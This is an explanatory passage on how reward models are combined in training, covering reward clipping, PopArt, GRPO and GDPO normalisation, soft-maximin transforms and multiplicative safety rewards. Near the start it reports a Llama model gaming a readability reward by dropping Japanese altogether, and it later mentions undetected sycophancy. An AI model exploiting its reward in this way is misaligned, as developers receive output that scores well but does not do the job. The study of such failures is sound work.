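(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is the total's, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. A covariance is negative when one reward tends to fall as the other rises, and if Xᵢ is negative enough, the reward correlates negatively with a total that includes it. Suppose two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.8. Their covariance is −1.6 and the total's variance is 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8, so the first reward's correlation with the total is −0.6/√1.8, or about −0.45. Training on the total would then tend to lower the first reward. If thumbs-up ratings conflicted this strongly with another of OpenAI's rewards, adding the ratings could have reversed that reward's effect instead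 of only diluting it.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, so that reward dominated training. A Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. It answered one request with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. Another language model, asked to judge overall quality, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

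### Clipping and rescaling in Atari games

Researchers met a similar problem a decade earlier, when they wanted one learning algorithm to play dozens of Atari games with very different scores. DQN, the best-known of these systems, clipped every reward to between −1 and +1. This kept the numbers manageable but made large and small rewards equal. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and eating a pellet is worth 25. After clipping, both are worth 1, so an agent would choose two pellets over one ghost, even when the ghost is worth 64 times as much as a pellet in the game.

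Clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, so the results tend to be good. It would work much worse for the kindergarten, because a life and a toy would earn the same reward.

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt, which keeps the original rewards and rescales what the network has to learn. The network predicts the total future reward from each action. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets for these predictions, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the mean and the standard deviation are both 100. A prediction of 300 points then corresponds to an output of 2. If a large prize raises the mean to 200 and the standard deviation to 400, the same prediction corresponds to 0.25. PopArt adjusts the network's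 last layer to give this output, so that changing the scale doesn't disturb what the network has already learned.

A ghost is still worth 64 pellets under PopArt, and the agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games, with a median improvement of only 0.4%. In Time Pilot it scored lower because it went straight for the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at everything and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the agents' short planning horizon of a dozen or so seconds.

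The benefit of rescaling was clearer when a single agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), an agent with PopArt reached a median of 101% of human performance without reward clipping, while one without PopArt stayed close to 0%. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in a simple game called Catch by 1,000. The agent with PopArt scored 0.996 and the one without it scored 0.002. When the rewards were a thousandth of their usual size, both agents did little better than chance, so PopArt did not protect against very small rewards in this test.

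Other researchers later had more success on Atari by compressing large targets, which keeps the reward for a ghost larger than the reward for a pellet but narrows the gap. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant method for unclipped rewards by then. A designer who clips or compresses the total still has to decide how much each reward in it should count. The same is true with PopArt, because dividing a total by 50 leaves its correlations with its two parts unchanged at 0.02 and 0.9998.

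### Normalising each reward before adding

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. It adds up each answer's rewards and calculates a training signal called the advantage:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. GRPO normalises the rewards only after adding them together, so a reward with a wide spread still dominates the advantage.

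*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO also loses information about how many goals an answer achieves. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer achieves neither goal and the other achieves one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer achieves both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. They are also the same for totals of 1 and 2.

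Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂)/σ₂ + …

The designer chooses the weights w. GDPO then normalises these sums across all the questions in a training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the signal larger. Some training runs failed without this step. With GDPO, an answer that achieves both goals has an advantage of 1.41 over the group average before the batch normalisation, compared with 0.71 for an answer that achieves one. GDPO also gives two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 50 the same correlation with the total, about 0.71, when their weights are equal.

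GDPO does not restore every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues mention three answers, two that achieve only one goal and a third that achieves only the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward separately, but with equal weights each answer's two advantages add up to zero. That seems acceptable, since equal weights give no reason to prefer one goal to the other.

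Liu and colleagues first trained small models to use software tools, with one reward for choosing the right tool and settings and another for following the required format. They then trained models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool use and a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

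| | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME: accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME: answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on all four measures, although both methods made the mathematics model less accurate. On two other sets of mathematics problems, however, the same model was slightly more accurate when trained with GRPO. On programming tasks with three rewards, models trained with the two methods solved about the same number of problems, but the GDPO-trained model's code had fewer bugs.

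Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each reward separately, without GDPO's final step across the batch. In their translation experiment, the Llama model went back to writing Japanese, and the judge preferred its translations to the original model's 69% of the time. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO to train models that search for information, and *Decomposer* (2026) used it to train models that turn sheet music into computer programs.

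### A fatal dose and a readable sentence

Separate normalisation works well when rewards differ in spread only because of their units, but it can go badly wrong when the difference reflects what is at stake. Suppose a model writes two answers to a question about a medicine. One recommends a fatal dose and gets a safety reward of −50, while the other is safe and gets 0. The dangerous answer is slightly easier to read, with a readability reward of 0.801 against 0.800. Adding the rewards directly favours the safe answer by almost 50. After separate normalisation, the dangerous answer scores −0.71 for safety and 0.71 for readability, and the safe answer scores the reverse. Both totals are zero, so training no longer favours the safe answer.

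A larger group helps only if the small differences are more evenly spread. If one of sixteen answers recommends a fatal dose, its normalised safety score is −3.75 and each of the others gets 0.25. But one spelling mistake among sixteen answers produces the same scores under a spelling reward. As with Bob's single wish under variance normalisation, how much a failure counts depends on its rarity and not its seriousness.

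GDPO sets new scales for every question, as in the approach Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call narrow. Calculating each reward's standard deviation over many questions would be closer to their broad approach. The tiny difference in readability would then stay tiny if readability usually varied much more, and the fatal dose would stay large if most safety problems were mild. But a few extreme questions could inflate a reward's standard deviation and make that reward count for too little on all the others.

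### Stopping a surplus from paying for a failure

Even with sensible scales, adding rewards lets a large enough success on one objective make up for any failure on another. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tried to prevent this in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper. An agent following a strict maximin rule would judge each action only by the objective on which that action does worst. But with dozens of objectives, almost every action makes something slightly worse, so the agent would usually do nothing.

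Smith and colleagues therefore transform each objective's score before adding. Their preferred function is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for gains
f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) for losses

The transformation gives gains diminishing returns and makes losses rapidly worse as they grow. Suppose an action scores 100 for performance and −5 for safety. The plain sum is 95, so the action looks excellent. After the transformation, the gain is worth about 4.6 and the loss about −147, so doing nothing, which is worth 0, is much better. Performance would have to reach about 10⁶⁴ to make up for the loss. A modest gain can still outweigh a small loss, since a gain of 0.2 is worth 0.18 and a loss of 0.1 is worth −0.11.

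A second function uses 1 − exp(−x) for gains as well, so it has a ceiling, like the bounded utility function that led an agent to refuse Pascal's mugger. If one objective loses more than about 0.69, no gain on a single other objective can make up for it. Smith and colleagues also tested two other functions. One adds x to the second function, so that further gains always add value. The other squares safety losses but leaves performance unchanged.

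Smith and colleagues compared these functions in four simple simulated worlds, where an agent had to deliver bottles, push a box or walk through doors. One reward measured success at the task and the other penalised side effects, such as dropping bottles or leaving doors open. They then multiplied one reward or the other by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 to see whether the agent still behaved well. They also tested an existing method for comparison, which first reduces side effects to an acceptable level and then improves performance.

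All the agents eventually learned to do about equally well, so they differed mainly in how many mistakes they made while learning. No method was best overall. In the world with breakable bottles, the preferred function scored 5.6 with the original rewards and 5.4 when the performance reward was a hundred times as large, while the version with a ceiling fell from 4.6 to −16.3. But when the penalty for side effects was a hundredth of its usual size, the preferred function scored only 0.03, probably because a penalty of 50 had become 0.5, where the curve is still nearly straight. In the box-pushing world, all five methods scored about −15 with this smaller penalty, compared with 11 for the best one at the original scale.

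These functions also amplify exaggerated losses. If someone overstates a loss of 5 as 20, a plain sum counts it four times as much, but the preferred function changes its value from −147 to about −485 million. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that scale matters a great deal and suggest rescaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1, without moving the zero point. This would remove the effect of arbitrary units while preserving the distinction between gains and losses, which GDPO loses by subtracting the group's mean. If every answer in a group is dangerous, for example, GDPO still gives the least dangerous ones a positive safety score.

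A smooth version of the minimum can even lead an agent to do worse on one objective on purpose, without improving another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes a version that averages the objectives' scores, giving each score J a weight of exp(−αJ), where α determines how closely the average follows the lowest score. With α at 1, scores of 1 and 0 have an average of about 0.27. If the first score rises to 10, the average falls to about 0.0005, because the higher score now has almost no weight. An agent maximising this average would therefore choose a first score of 1 over a first score of 10.

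Research on such functions has since extended to language models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms for finding behaviour that remains good even if the designer has specified the utility function somewhat wrongly. The utility functions it covers include ones with diminishing returns. Its experiments include safety training for language models, but they test whether the algorithms converge, not whether the models become safer.

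### Making a safety term heavy on purpose

A designer may want safety to dominate, so it would be a mistake to prevent any reward from dominating. Normalising the rewards and then giving safety a large weight makes that weight a deliberate choice that doesn't depend on units, but it may not have the intended effect. In the mathematics experiment, writing short answers was much easier for the models than writing correct ones. Both methods reached nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while accuracy fell. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers were too long, and only reducing it to a quarter had a clear effect.

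Liu and colleagues got better results by making one reward conditional on the other, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, which was higher than before training, though 12.3% of answers now exceeded the length limit. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect. A designer could make rewards for friendliness or style conditional on safety in the same way, so that they could not compensate for a dangerous answer.

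OpenAI used a related method for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer has a safety score of 0, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. If the model can't safely give someone what they ask for, it can still earn a reward by explaining why and suggesting alternatives. As with Nash's product of gains, the units of the two scores don't affect how answers rank.

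Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. When a request could have either an innocent or a harmful purpose, the model trained with the product of the rewards gave safer answers than the one trained to refuse. When the request was clearly malicious, the two were about equally safe. OpenAI ran these tests itself and used a language model to grade the answers.

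When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a more helpful answer can still beat a safer one. A borderline answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.7, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6. A designer who disagrees with this ranking could square the safety score, which lowers the first reward to 0.49. Serious and catastrophic violations both have a safety score of 0, so they earn the same reward.

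No weight or formula helps if the failure never appears in training. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and training compares sixteen answers to each question. About 99.8% of the groups then contain no dangerous answer, so every answer in them gets the same safety reward, and normalisation removes it even if it is multiplied by a million. Designers have to look for questions that provoke the failure, and OpenAI's testers weren't specifically looking for sycophancy.

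Someone also has to decide how much weight to give the safety term. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) describes how self-driving cars choose a path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and Wang says nobody claims the weights represent a defensible ethical judgment about risk. A weight that produces smooth driving in tests may therefore determine how much danger a cyclist faces, without anyone having directly considered that question.

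Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, set the weights more deliberately for heart transplants. Instead of asking people to choose between two patients, they asked them to compare the results of different policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after surgery and fairness. From about 40 comparisons per person, they inferred the weight each participant gave each result. Their optimised policy achieved 95% of the best possible score on the combined weights, compared with 66% for the current American policy. They designed the new policy to maximise that score, so some improvement was to be expected. Each participant's weights add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by using larger numbers, but someone who cares almost only about deaths on the waiting list can put almost all of their weight there.
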